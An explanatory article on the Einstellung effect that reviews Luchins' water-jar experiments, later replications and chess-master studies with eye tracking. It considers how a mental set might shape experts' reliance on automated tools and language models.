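# The Einstellung effect and expert judgement with automated tools

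## What the Einstellung effect is and how it could affect the use of tools

The Einstellung effect is the failure to find a better solution to a problem because a familiar or earlier one comes to mind first. *Einstellung* is German for "attitude" or "setting". Psychologists writing in English often use "set" instead, meaning a readiness to treat a new problem in the way that worked before. This readiness is usually useful. For example, an accountant who recognises a common invoicing error can correct it without working out afresh what went wrong. But it causes trouble when a new problem resembles the old ones but has a better answer, or when the old answer has stopped working. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, call such failures the downside of a normally efficient mechanism, and add that people do not notice when it happens to them.

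The American psychologist Abraham Luchins first demonstrated the effect in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles about water jars, and later researchers found it in chess masters solving chess problems. Both lines of work use critical problems, which can be solved by the familiar method or a better one, and extinction problems, where the familiar method fails but another works. The chess papers call these 2-solution and 1-solution problems. Someone who uses the familiar method on a critical problem still solves it, though less efficiently, but someone who then declares an extinction problem impossible doesn't solve it at all.

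An automated tool is any system that gives an expert an answer, a score, an alert or a recommendation. Examples range from a simple alarm to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Experts who use these tools sometimes follow a wrong output and sometimes disregard a right one. The Einstellung effect could explain either mistake, but so could quite different causes, and few studies of automated tools set out to distinguish between them.

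### Neighbouring failures

Several other failures can look much like the Einstellung effect to an observer. In functional fixedness, the usual use of an object keeps people from seeing another use for it. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, which recurs in recent work on AI search such as *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), people see a box of tacks as a container and miss that it could hold up a candle. In anchoring, a first value or answer influences a later judgement. It can shift an estimate of a house price even where there is no better method to overlook. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define confirmation bias as the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information that supports an existing belief, whereas a chess player can miss a better move without believing that the familiar one is best. A person may also simply lack the knowledge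 to find the better solution, and would have missed it even if the familiar one had never occurred to them.

In research on automated tools, automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Romeo and Conti call these errors of commission and errors of omission. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

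Calibrated reliance lies between these. Romeo and Conti describe it as relying on automation when its information is accurate and not otherwise, but nobody knows when deciding whether it is accurate. A definition that experts could act on has to be based on likelihood, so that they follow the tool when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than their own judgement. A perfectly calibrated expert will therefore sometimes accept a wrong answer without having made an error of reasoning.

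These terms describe what people do with a tool's output but don't explain why. In their review of 35 experiments, Romeo and Conti trace automation bias to trust, mental workload, the difficulty of checking an output and the general wish to save effort. A nurse may follow a wrong dosage recommendation without thinking because the program has been right all year, or because six other patients are waiting. The Einstellung effect is another possible cause of automation bias.

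### Where a misleading set can come from

An expert's habitual solution can create a misleading mental set when the expert uses a tool. Suppose that a structural engineer has fixed a dozen swaying footbridges by adding heavier beams. For the next bridge, her design software lists a small damper as a cheaper remedy, but she scans the list only for beam sizes. An observer might call this algorithm aversion, though she may have no opinion about algorithms. Such habits have had serious consequences. In *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) cite James Reason's work on accidents in which experienced operators, including nuclear power-station controllers, kept to well-practised routines after a malfunction had made those routines inappropriate.

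A tool's suggestion can also create the mental set. Suppose a lawyer asks a language model why a contract might be unenforceable, and the model suggests a problem with the notice period. He spends the afternoon on notice periods and never checks whether the person who signed had the authority to sign, which he would normally have asked within minutes. The outward result is automation bias, and it occurs because the tool's suggestion kept him from using knowledge that would have solved the problem.

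A third origin is a habit of accepting or overriding the machine. For example, a hospital pharmacist who has dismissed several hundred alerts about drug interactions, nearly all of them trivial, might dismiss an important one with the same two clicks. The habit is a way of handling the tool and need not involve any idea about drugs. Someone who has clicked "accept" several hundred times could likewise keep accepting out of habit.

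Two of the experiments that Romeo and Conti review may help explain how such habits form. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that users tend to carry trust learned with one AI system over to another, which people rarely do between human teammates. If so, an expert may have a habit of accepting a tool before first using it. Neither result shows that a mental set formed, because ordinary beliefs about a system's reliability would produce the same behaviour.

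These origins can overlap, because a tool may suggest what the expert would have thought of anyway. Nobody can then tell whether the tool's suggestion or the expert's own idea blocked the alternatives.

### Four conditions for the effect

A mistake and a familiar idea are not enough to show that the idea caused the mistake. Four conditions make a reasonable test:

1. An earlier solution comes to mind first.
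2. A better one is available.
3. Comparable people without the earlier solution find the better one.
4. The person keeps examining the first solution while believing that they are looking for others.

The conditions come from the designs of the classic experiments. They are not a standard instrument. They have no scoring scheme, and another reader of the same experiments might draw up a different list.

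Luchins knew which solution came first because he had taught it through practice problems, and the chess researchers asked players to think aloud to find out. If an automated tool shows its output before the expert has looked at the case, the tool's answer probably came first, but an expert who has already studied the case may have had their own idea by then.

The second condition depends on what information the person had at the time. If only a later laboratory test revealed the better answer, that answer was not available to a doctor who looked at a scan the week before.

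The third condition rules out lack of knowledge. Bilalić and colleagues added an extinction problem to an earlier chess design for this purpose. They argued that without one, nobody could tell whether players who missed the better line were distracted by the familiar one or did not know the better line. A control group that never sees the earlier solution serves a similar purpose, and studies of automated tools often include a comparable group of experts who judge the same cases unaided.

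Comparing accuracy with an unaided group cannot always distinguish the Einstellung effect from automation bias, though. Suppose that unaided doctors diagnose a case correctly and that doctors who first see a wrong machine answer do not. The right diagnosis may never have occurred to the doctors with the machine, or they may have thought of it and given it up because they took the machine to be the better judge. The accuracy figures would be the same either way, but the second case is automation bias without any Einstellung effect, since the doctors did find the better solution.

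The fourth condition helps distinguish a blocked search from deference and from a sensible decision to stop at an answer that is good enough. It comes from recordings of chess players' eye movements, which showed that they kept looking at the familiar solution while reporting that they were searching for another. The condition is hard to meet because it requires a record of what the person attended to as well as a report of what they thought they were doing. Even Luchins' experiments do not meet it, and in 2010 Bilalić and colleagues still listed eye-tracking during the water-jar task as future work. A case that meets the first three conditions, with no evidence either way on the fourth, is therefore a possible instance of the effect but could also be deference.

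### One idea or many repetitions

Psychologists disagree on how much the term should cover. The narrow reading stays close to Luchins' design, in which exposure to several problems with similar solutions induces the habitual approach (Ellis and Reingold, 2014, *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*). On this reading, a mental set requires repeated practice, because solving one problem after another in the same way makes the method hard to abandon.

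On the wide reading, one activated idea is enough to produce the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, define the effect by the first idea that comes to mind when a problem has familiar features. In their account, recognising a situation activates a schema, a body of organised knowledge for dealing with that type of situation. The schema directs attention towards information that fits it and away from information that does not. The person therefore finds mostly supporting information, becomes more certain that the schema is the right one, and considers alternatives less. This process does not require a run of practice problems, and their chess experiments had none.

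Bilalić and colleagues also propose that the same mechanism causes a range of other biases, as when doctors miss signs that conflict with their first opinion or scientists ignore results that count against a favoured theory. They extend the idea to memory, where people given the names of some American states as examples then recall fewer states than people given none, and to perception, where people who briefly see a black three of hearts often report a red one. They offer this as a hypothesis and leave the testing to later work. Their caution is warranted because similar failures can have different causes. A scientist may neglect an awkward result out of loyalty to a theory or concern for a career, without any narrowing of attention. If the hypothesis is right, the Einstellung effect and confirmation bias differ more in the situations where they occur than in their mechanism.

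The chess experiments cannot show which of the two readings is correct. Bilalić and colleagues left out practice problems because skilled players already knew the familiar checkmate pattern very well, so a defender of the narrow reading could argue that the players' years of chess served as the practice.

The anagram experiment by Ellis and Reingold has the same problem. They gave 60 students groups of six letters, with three in the centre, and asked for a five-letter word that used all three central letters and two of the others. The central letters sometimes spelled a word and were sometimes scrambled. The two types appeared in random order, so that a run of similar anagrams could not create a mental set. Correct solutions took an average of 15.3 seconds when the central letters spelled a word and 13.4 seconds when they did not. The students solved 51.7 per cent of the first type and 53.8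 per cent of the second, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A single familiar word therefore slowed the students but hardly affected how many anagrams they solved, and they had all been practising words since childhood.

Whether a single wrong suggestion from an automated tool can produce the Einstellung effect depends on whether a mental set needs repetition to form. If it does, the suggestion could produce the effect only by calling up something the expert has long practised, or after a series of good outputs has built a habit of accepting them. The effect should then strengthen as experience with the tool accumulates, and the first day of use should be the safest. If one activated idea is enough, a plausible suggestion could block a better answer on that first day, even for an expert who distrusts the tool, because the mechanism works through attention and does not require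 trust. An experiment could test these predictions by varying how many correct outputs people see before the wrong one.

Among the examples that support the wide reading, the memory experiment with American states most resembles getting a suggestion from a machine, since the interfering ideas came from outside the person. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when people read a language model's ideas, those ideas may dominate what they retrieve from memory and suppress alternatives they could otherwise have produced. The paper presents a framework for product development, and on this point it relies on older memory research rather than a new measurement. Coming up with many product ideas is also a different task from finding the one correct diagnosis.

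Even on the wide reading, some suggestions should be harder for an expert to look past than others. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave problems to 17 expert and 17 novice players. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three others the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too. A single problem of the first type is weak evidence, and the familiar move came from the players' own knowledge of chess, not from a machine. If the pattern applies to automated tools, an expert should usually reject an absurd output and keep looking, but would be more likely to be misled by a good second-best answer that passes a quick check.

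## Luchins' water-jar experiments

Luchins published his water-jar experiments in 1942 in his doctoral thesis, *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, but the basic design was older. Between about 1925 and 1930, Karl Zener and Karl Duncker in Berlin trained people to solve one type of problem in one way, then gave them a test problem with an obvious, simple solution. The trained people usually overlooked it, while untrained people tended to find it. Zener and Duncker never published this work, but in a master's thesis at McGill University, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman (1951) names it as the source of Luchins' experiments. Luchins went on to test thousands of people, from schoolchildren to adults.

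### The problems and their arithmetic

Each problem gives the capacities of three jars, A, B and C, and an amount of water to measure out. The jars have no markings, so the only way to get the right amount is to fill whole jars and pour water from one into another. This amounts to adding and subtracting the three capacities, which people did on paper in the original version.

After an example to explain the task, people solved five practice problems. In one of them, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill jar B, fill jar A from it once, which leaves 106, and then fill jar C from it twice, which leaves 100. As a formula, this is B − A − 2C. The same formula solves all five practice problems, and nothing simpler does.

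Two critical problems came next. In one, the jars hold 15, 39 and 3 units and the target is 18. The practised formula still works (39 − 15 − 2 × 3 = 18), but so does adding the contents of jars A and C (15 + 3 = 18).

The extinction problem came next, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practised formula fails because it gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42. The solution is to fill jar A and pour off enough to fill jar C, which leaves 28 − 3 = 25.

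| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

The extinction problem looks like the others. If its jar B held 59 units instead of 76, the long formula would give 25 and it would be a critical problem. People therefore have to do the arithmetic to discover that the formula no longer works.

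Luchins then gave two more critical problems to see whether people returned to the long method after it had failed once. A control group skipped the practice problems and started with the critical ones.

### How many people missed the short method

Over 80 per cent of the practised group used the long method on the critical problems, and 64 per cent then failed the extinction problem, compared with only 5 per cent of the control group. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, take these figures from *Rigidity of Behavior* (1959), by Luchins and his wife, Edith Hirsch Luchins. The control figure matters most here because it shows how easy the extinction problem is for people who haven't practised the long method.

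Failing once with the long method did not stop people from using it either. Shulman reports that one group of college freshmen in Luchins' experiments used the long method for 77 per cent of their solutions to the first two critical problems. After the extinction problem, which the long method could not solve, they still used it for more than 60 per cent of their solutions to the last two.

Bilalić and colleagues explain that people rarely notice this happening because the old method still gives a right answer on a critical problem, so they have no hint that a better one exists. When a habit carried over from an earlier task makes their performance worse, they can usually tell and correct it.

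### Time pressure and "Don't be blind"

The Luchinses' book describes a much harsher version of the experiment, run as a speed test with 98 elementary-school pupils. The experimenters told the children that the test was timed, that the principal and teachers would look at the results, and that their grades would depend on it. During the test, the experimenters remarked that the children were much slower than pupils in lower grades. Some children looked tearful.

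Under ordinary conditions, 70 per cent of the children's solutions to the critical problems used the long method, and 58 per cent of the children failed the extinction problem. In the speed test, 98 per cent of solutions to the critical problems used the long method, and 95 of the 98 children (97 per cent) failed the extinction problem. College students who took a speed test showed a similar pattern, even though the experimenters had told them to use the direct method to avoid the children's mistakes.

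It isn't clear how much of the children's failure on the extinction problem came from a mental set. A frightened child may run out of time, or be too upset to subtract 3 from 28. Both groups of children had done the practice problems, so comparing them cannot separate these causes. Separating them would require a third group that took the speed test without the practice problems.

Experiments that Shulman summarises partly separate the effects of time from those of stress. Rokeach changed only how long people had between seeing a problem and writing down a solution, and those with less time gave more rigid solutions. Harris (1950) put people under emotional stress, for example by having the experimenter treat them abusively or by telling them they had neurotic tendencies. The stressed group took longer than the unstressed group to solve the extinction problem but was no more likely to use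 the long method on the critical one. In his experiment, stress made it harder to abandon a mental set but did not make people quicker to form one.

Luchins also tested a warning by having some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, before the first critical one. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half of them then found the A + C solution. Fewer than a fifth did in the unwarned group that Bilalić and colleagues describe, but the samples may differ in other ways, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

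In a sample of 483 children, the warned boys found more direct solutions than the warned girls, but the difference between boys and girls was not statistically reliable among children without the warning. Luchins found that children understood the warning in many ways, and some took it as just a few more words to remember. Such misreadings were more common among the girls. The warning doesn't specify what a person might be blind to, so a pupil who thinks the test is about careful arithmetic could respond by checking 39 − 15 − 6 twice. Modern warnings about AI errors can be just as general.

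In 1950 the Luchinses judged their attempts to prevent or weaken the set "quite ineffective" on the whole, according to a summary by Psychology Software Tools, a company that supplies a computer version of the task. The result for the "Don't be blind" warning suggests a less gloomy verdict, although many people who received it still used the long method.

### How much practice it takes

Luchins claimed that practice problems after the first made no difference, but he offered no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, were apparently the first to test this properly. They randomly assigned 81 American undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Everyone then solved two critical problems, one extinction problem and two more critical problems, working alone at a computer.

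| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early critical problems (%) | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the extinction problem (%) | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Short method on both later critical problems (%) | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

Almost all the students got the critical problems right, so practice changed their method but not their accuracy. On the extinction problem, practice affected whether they found an answer. Crooks and McNeil estimated that each additional practice problem reduced the odds of using the short method on both early critical problems by a factor of 1.16 and the odds of solving the extinction problem by a factor of 1.10, and they concluded that Luchins was wrong.

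He was less wrong about the critical problems than about the extinction problem. Use of the short method fell from 76 to 22 per cent after a single practice problem, which was most of the total drop. Success on the extinction problem hardly changed over the first ten practice problems, then fell to 75 and 43 per cent with more practice. One example was apparently enough to create a mental set that made people overlook a better method while the old one still worked, but it took many more before a large share of them got stuck when the old method failed.

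The groups were small, so this pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The reported totals and percentages are consistent with groups of 9 to 21 students, and the 43 per cent would then be 6 out of 14 students. The evidence for the decline on the extinction problem is also much weaker than the evidence for the early critical problems, and is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold.

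Boredom is another possible explanation, since the students with 40 practice problems spent up to half an hour longer on the task. Crooks and McNeil doubt that tiredness played a major part, because these students solved their fortieth practice problem much faster than their first. But a bored student who has stopped thinking could also answer quickly. A better check would be to give another group 40 varied problems with no common solution and see whether they also fail the extinction problem.

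The results also show that Luchins' 64 per cent failure rate is a poor guide to how often other people would fail. In 2009, every student who had five practice problems, the number Luchins used, solved the extinction problem. Luchins tested many schoolchildren, whereas these students were undergraduates who moved on to each new problem when they were ready. Chance could also account for some of the difference, because the group had only about 11 students.

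The figures also don't show what happens after years of practice. Some theories of skill predict that performance eventually recovers, because people have more attention for the details of a new problem once a method has become automatic. Crooks and McNeil found no sign of recovery up to 40 problems, but they accept that 40 may be too few. Bilalić and colleagues point out that people who have just solved a few introductory water-jar problems can hardly count as experts.

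### Whether keeping a working method is a mistake

A person who has practised B − A − 2C can apply it to a critical problem in a few seconds. Shulman objected in 1951 that stopping to look for a shorter solution would probably take longer than using the long one. On this view, most of Luchins' participants were behaving sensibly. Luchins accepted that habits can be useful, but saw a danger when "the habit masters the individual".

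Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, turned a version of this objection into a mathematical model and tested it on the data in Luchins' thesis. In the model, people start with preferences from past experience and adjust them to get as much reward as they can in the time available. The less time they have, the closer they should stay to their old preferences. After five problems with the same solution, it is reasonable to try that solution first on the sixth, particularly in a speed test. Binz and Schulz report that the model can explain all the effects they examined, including those of time pressure and of telling people to pay more attention.

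The good fit shows that people using limited time well could have produced Luchins' results, but not that his participants weighed the time and effort of searching. Someone who never thinks of A + C because B − A − 2C takes up all their attention writes down the same answer as someone who decides a shortcut isn't worth looking for.

The objection is strong for the critical problems, because the long method gives a correct answer and a participant who was asked only to measure out 18 units has done so. Some later researchers have resolved this by changing the instructions. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, required participants to apply "the simplest and shortest solution", so anyone who kept to the long method was not following the instructions.

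The objection is much weaker for the extinction problem, because the long method no longer works. It gives 42 and the person needs 25. The control group's 5 per cent failure rate shows that the search for another method would have been short, so giving up saves very little effort and leaves the person without the answer. Time and effort can still explain some failures, because a participant who gets 42 may reasonably suspect a subtraction error and use up the remaining time checking it.

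Shulman designed an experiment in which the habitual method clearly took more effort. He replaced the jars with paper mazes and had 22 first-year students trace them while watching their hand only in a mirror. In the first six mazes, the only open route was a long zigzag, which was so hard to trace in a mirror that some students took up to ten minutes on the first maze. In the next two mazes, a short, straight path was also open, and students could trace it in a few seconds with one upward stroke.

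Twenty of the 22 students still took the zigzag on the first of these mazes, and 19 did so on the second. In the extinction maze, a barrier blocked the zigzag, but 15 students started along it, and most of them drew through the barrier without seeing it. All the students who had kept to the zigzag said afterwards that they had not noticed the open path. The two who had not kept to it had looked over each maze before starting to trace.

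A second group of 22 students traced the same mazes without a mirror, which made the zigzag much easier. Nineteen took it on the first critical maze but only 12 on the second, and seven tried it on the extinction maze. More students therefore kept to the long route when it took more effort. That is the opposite of what one would expect if they were simply saving effort, although the mirror probably also made it harder to look around. Shulman thought the students became so absorbed in controlling the pencil that they lost sight of the goal.

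Experiments with real water give the effort explanation more support. *Einstellung defused* reports two experiments in which some people solved the jar problems with real jars at a sink and others on paper. Those at the sink kept using the long method significantly less. Filling and emptying a large jar is more tedious than writing 39 − 15 − 6, so they had more reason to look for a shortcut. They could also see and handle the jars, which may have suggested other combinations. The Luchinses had tried real jars in 1950 with little success, and thought that people had carried over their attitudes toward school arithmetic.

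More direct evidence comes from people who are already looking for another solution, since they have accepted the effort of searching. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit disorder, summarises two such findings from water-jar research. When people thought aloud while searching for an alternative, they kept wrongly starting with the jar that begins the familiar solution. Eye-tracking suggested that people who never switched to the better method kept attending to the parts of the old one. These results nearly meet the last of the four conditions, which Luchins' own experiments could not. They also fit badly with the idea that people stay with the old method only because they have decided not to search.

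A group at Nagoya University has used a five-jar version to compare people who find the shorter solution with people who don't. In one problem from *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, the jars hold 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units and the target is 14. The trained solution is 79 − 24 − 41 and the shorter one is 79 − 65. Both start with the 79-unit jar, so a person can make the right first move and still miss the shorter solution. The task required no special knowledge, so differences in expertise cannot explain which of the 60 students found it.

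### The water jars as a test of personality

After 1942, many psychologists began using the water jars to measure how rigid a person was. If some people keep to the long method and others do not, the difference might reflect a lasting trait. Shulman describes several such studies. Meer and Gebhard (1950) divided people into secure and insecure personalities and found that only insecure people failed the extinction problem. Cowen and Thompson (1950) used inkblot tests and linked rigidity on the jars to limited imagination and a narrow range of interests.

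Luchins rejected this reading. He thought the effect came from special factors in the situation, not from a general tendency in the person. The Luchinses' 1959 book contains some evidence for his view. Children who showed the effect had IQs from 51 to 160, and those who did not had IQs from 75 to 155, so intelligence did little to distinguish the two groups. The book also describes a 1951 experiment in which Solomon gave people who stuttered and fluent speakers three tests of mental set. On a hidden-word test, which the experimenters called a "speech test", 58 per cent of the people who stuttered gave habitual solutions to the first two critical problems, compared with 4 per cent of the fluent speakers. The two groups hardly differed on the arithmetic and maze tests. If people who stutter were generally more rigid, they should have done worse on all three.

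Age seems to make a difference. Ross (1952) found that 65 per cent of a group with an average age of about 61 failed the extinction problem, compared with 29 per cent of a group averaging 37, after taking IQ, schooling and occupation into account. But a difference between age groups does not show that the test can identify which people of the same age are more rigid.

Another practical weakness of the test is that it works only once. When Shulman gave his students a second series of mazes straight after the first, almost all of them looked for the short path from the beginning. For the same reason, Crooks and McNeil had to exclude 16 students who had already heard of the water jars. Psychologists normally check whether a test measures a lasting trait by repeating it to see whether the same people get similar scores, but here the first attempt gives away the answer.

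In his 1956 review, *The Water-Jar Einstellung Test as a Measure of Rigidity*, Levitt was not persuaded that the test was a valid measure of rigidity. Later results on practice give another reason for doubt. A student who finds the answer after five practice problems might miss it after forty, and a psychologist using the longer version would then record the same student as rigid.

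## Chess masters who miss the shorter mate

Luchins' participants had used the long method for only a few minutes when it began to mislead them. Chess players spend years learning winning patterns, and official ratings measure their skill. Chess experiments can therefore test whether the Einstellung effect also affects experts in their own field, and how much it lowers their level of play.

### Two positions that differ by one bishop

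A chess player wins by checkmate, or mate, attacking the opponent's king so that it cannot escape. In the main experiment of *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić and colleagues showed players a position in which White could force mate in two ways and asked them to find the shortest mate.

The familiar way, known as smothered mate, takes five moves. It relies on the knight, the only piece that can jump over others and so attack a surrounded king. The white queen first drives the black king into the corner, and the knight joins the attack. On the fourth move White sacrifices the queen on g8, next to the king. A black rook has to capture it, which blocks the king's last escape square. The knight then moves to f7 and gives mate. Players learn this trick young and tend to remember it.

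The less familiar mate takes three moves and starts with the same queen move. On the second move, White plays the queen to h6 instead of moving the knight. Whatever Black does, the queen gives mate on the next move.

The extinction version of the problem moves one black bishop from c6 to h5 and changes nothing else. From h5 the bishop guards f7, so it can capture the knight that arrives there to give mate, but the three-move mate still works.

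Thirty-four strong players, from Candidate Masters to Grand Masters, tried the critical version. They had unlimited time and thought aloud. Those who missed the short mate then tried the extinction version. Another 24 players, of average to good club strength, saw only the extinction version.

| Skill level | Standard deviations above average | Players | Found the short mate, both mates possible (%) | Found the short mate, only that one possible (%) |
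|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 5.5 | 6 | 100 | Not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| Master | 4 | 11 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | Not tested | 63 |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | Not tested | 13 |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | Not tested | 0 |

All 34 players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Three of the six International Masters and two of the 11 Masters found the shorter mate, but none of the 11 Candidate Masters did. Everyone who missed it found it once the bishop had moved, so they had the knowledge they needed.

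This result is milder than Luchins', since many of his participants failed the extinction problem altogether. But the chess players were still slow. Candidate Masters, who had just studied an almost identical board, took two minutes on average. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić and colleagues report that seeing the earlier board slowed players down. Those who had first tried the critical version took 78 seconds to solve the extinction version, while players of similar strength who saw only the extinction version took 37. The smothered mate apparently kept distracting players after it no longer worked.

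Other experts did not expect the critical version to be hard. Twelve of them looked at both solutions and guessed that 86 per cent of International Masters, 74 per cent of Masters and 59 per cent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. One told the researchers that they would have to find a harder problem. Hindsight probably inflated these guesses, because a three-move mate looks obvious to someone who has just seen it.

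Bilalić and colleagues took the idea of using smothered mate from Pertti Saariluoma, whose 1990 experiments they describe and try to improve on. Saariluoma gave 12 players four practice problems with smothered mates, much as Luchins had done with water jars. He then gave them a critical problem that also had two shorter solutions, and ten of the 12 missed both. Next, half the players practised one of the shorter solutions and half practised the other. When they saw the critical problem again, the players found the solution they had just practised but overlooked the other one, so the extra practice had replaced one mental set with another.

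In another experiment, Saariluoma gave six players problems with a familiar solution and a better one. They chose the familiar solution 67 per cent of the time and the better one 11 per cent. Six matched players received versions without the familiar solution and found the better one 69 per cent of the time.

Bilalić and colleagues object that Saariluoma did not give an extinction problem to the players who missed the better solution, so those players may not have known it. His matched group partly answers this, but with only six players in each group, one or two who happened to know more could change the result. Bilalić and colleagues also point out that he asked players to find a mate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking further, and that only three of his players had ratings above 2100.

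### A cost of three standard deviations

Chess ratings can be used to measure the effect. The average Elo rating is 1500, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings are spread around the average, is 200 points. A Candidate Master rated about 2100 is therefore three standard deviations above average. Bilalić and colleagues in effect asked how weak a player would have to be to do as badly on the board without the smothered mate.

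Fifty per cent of International Masters succeeded on the critical version, close to the 63 per cent of Class A players who succeeded on the extinction version. In the same comparison, 18 per cent of Masters and 13 per cent of Class B players succeeded, as did none of the Candidate Masters or Class C players. The groups in each pair are about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, apart, a gap at which the stronger player has almost no chance of losing.

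These comparisons depend on very few people. One more success among the eight Class B players would have doubled their score. The comparison between Candidate Masters and Class C players is weaker still, because both groups scored zero on a problem that was too hard for them and could still differ a lot in ability.

A second experiment avoids the zeros. Bilalić and colleagues gave 36 other strong players five new positions, with the ordinary instruction to find the best move within five minutes. In one of them, a knight check wins material, but sacrificing the queen forces mate in three. All the experts solved the easiest position, and the other four gave these averages:

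| Experts, familiar move possible | Found the best move (%) | Weaker players, familiar move removed | Found the best move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International and Grand Masters | 92 | Class A | 91 |
| Masters | 69 | Class B | 66 |
| Candidate Masters | 35 | Class C | 47 |

The gap is again about three standard deviations. It is slightly larger for the Candidate Masters, who did worse than average players. Once again, every expert who missed a best move found it when the familiar move was no longer possible.

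The two experiments agree, which makes the estimate more believable, but it applies only to positions like the ones the researchers chose, where a familiar idea competes with a better one. In most games the familiar idea is often the best one, and knowing it is an advantage, so a Candidate Master who misses the short mate does not play like an average player for the rest of the game.

### Where the players looked

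In the smothered-mate experiment, the players who missed the short mate spent only eight or nine seconds looking for it after seeing the familiar one, while those who found it spent seven to ten. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the successful players did not just try for longer. But if Candidate Masters needed two minutes to find the short mate on the extinction board, they may simply have given up too soon on the critical one.

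*Why good thoughts block better ones* reports the eye-tracking study, in which an infrared camera followed the gaze of five Candidate Masters as they looked at the critical version. In a 2014 article for *Scientific American*, Bilalić and colleagues report that all five insisted, after an average of 37 seconds, that smothered mate was the fastest way to win. Unexposed players took just as long to find the short mate on the extinction board, so a lack of time would not explain the failure. However, the researchers give the two 37-second figures in separate articles, and the match could be a coincidence or a mistake.

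To analyse the recordings, Bilalić and colleagues picked out squares that mattered to only one of the solutions. These were f7, g8 and g5 for the smothered mate, and b2, g7, h6 and h7 for the short mate. They then compared how much time the players spent on each group from the start of the search to the end.

All five players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but throughout this time they kept looking back at the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on the others. A comparison group, who saw only the extinction version, at first divided their attention about equally, then started to concentrate on the squares of the short mate shortly before they announced it.

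The five players were shocked when Bilalić and colleagues told them that the short mate had been possible on the first board. "It is a different problem; it must be," one said.

This study meets all four conditions for the Einstellung effect, although its evidence comes from five people looking at one position. The smothered mate came to mind first, a better solution was available, and comparable players found it when the smothered mate was impossible. The eye movements also show that the players kept examining their first solution while they believed they were looking for others.

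### How the first idea keeps its hold

Bilalić and colleagues propose that the first idea a person has controls what they pay attention to next.

A strong player remembers thousands of common arrangements of pieces, which psychologists call chunks, along with the moves that usually work in them. The queen, the knight and the exposed king match a familiar chunk, and smothered mate comes to mind within seconds. The player then checks that it works by looking at the squares it needs, to see whether the rook can capture on g8 and whether f7 is safe for the knight. The answers are all encouraging, because smothered mate does work here.

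The player now looks for a shorter mate but, still thinking of the smothered mate, looks back at f7 and g8. The player pays little attention to the squares around h6 and h7, and doesn't recognise the arrangement that might have brought the short mate to mind. After a few seconds, the player has found nothing new, takes this as a sign that there is no shorter mate, and honestly reports having looked for one.

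In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić and colleagues also suggest that players recall the short mate more slowly because they have met it less often and in fewer settings. The two explanations can work together. If the rarer pattern needs a stronger reminder, a player who hardly looks at h6 is unlikely to get one.

However, the eye movements cannot show whether players miss the short mate because they keep looking at f7, or keep looking at f7 because they recall no other idea. Researchers could test this by making h6 flash briefly during the search. If attention is the cause, more players should then find the short mate.

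Time spent looking at a square is also an imperfect guide to what a player is thinking. Sheridan and Reingold found that experts who had found a better move elsewhere on the board still glanced back at the area of the familiar one, some of them to work out how the new move would help their pieces there. These glances were shorter and more frequent than those of players who chose the familiar move, so the researchers recommend counting glances as well as measuring their total time.

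### When the familiar answer is good enough

Smothered mate wins the game, so players who settled for it had no warning that they had missed anything. Sheridan and Reingold wanted to know whether players would be as drawn to a familiar move if it was a mistake. They built four positions in which a well-known mate seemed available in one corner of the board, but one of Black's pieces prevented it. In one position the familiar move still helped White, although a move elsewhere was better. In the other three it was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position. The researchers mixed in eight unrelated problems to disguise the experiment's purpose.

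Eight of the 17 players in each group chose the familiar move when it was good but inferior, but no expert chose it when it was a blunder. Experts and novices who chose the good familiar move kept looking at that corner until they answered, while the nine other experts gradually looked away and found one of the best moves. When the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and novices looked away from the corner over time. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder provides feedback. Players have a reason to start again when they see that the familiar move loses a queen, and to stop when they see that it helps.

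Interviews afterwards showed that players chose the good but inferior move for different reasons. Two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices miscalculated and thought it gave mate, so they had no reason to look for a better move. The rest thought it improved White's position, and several experts were unsure whether it was the best move.

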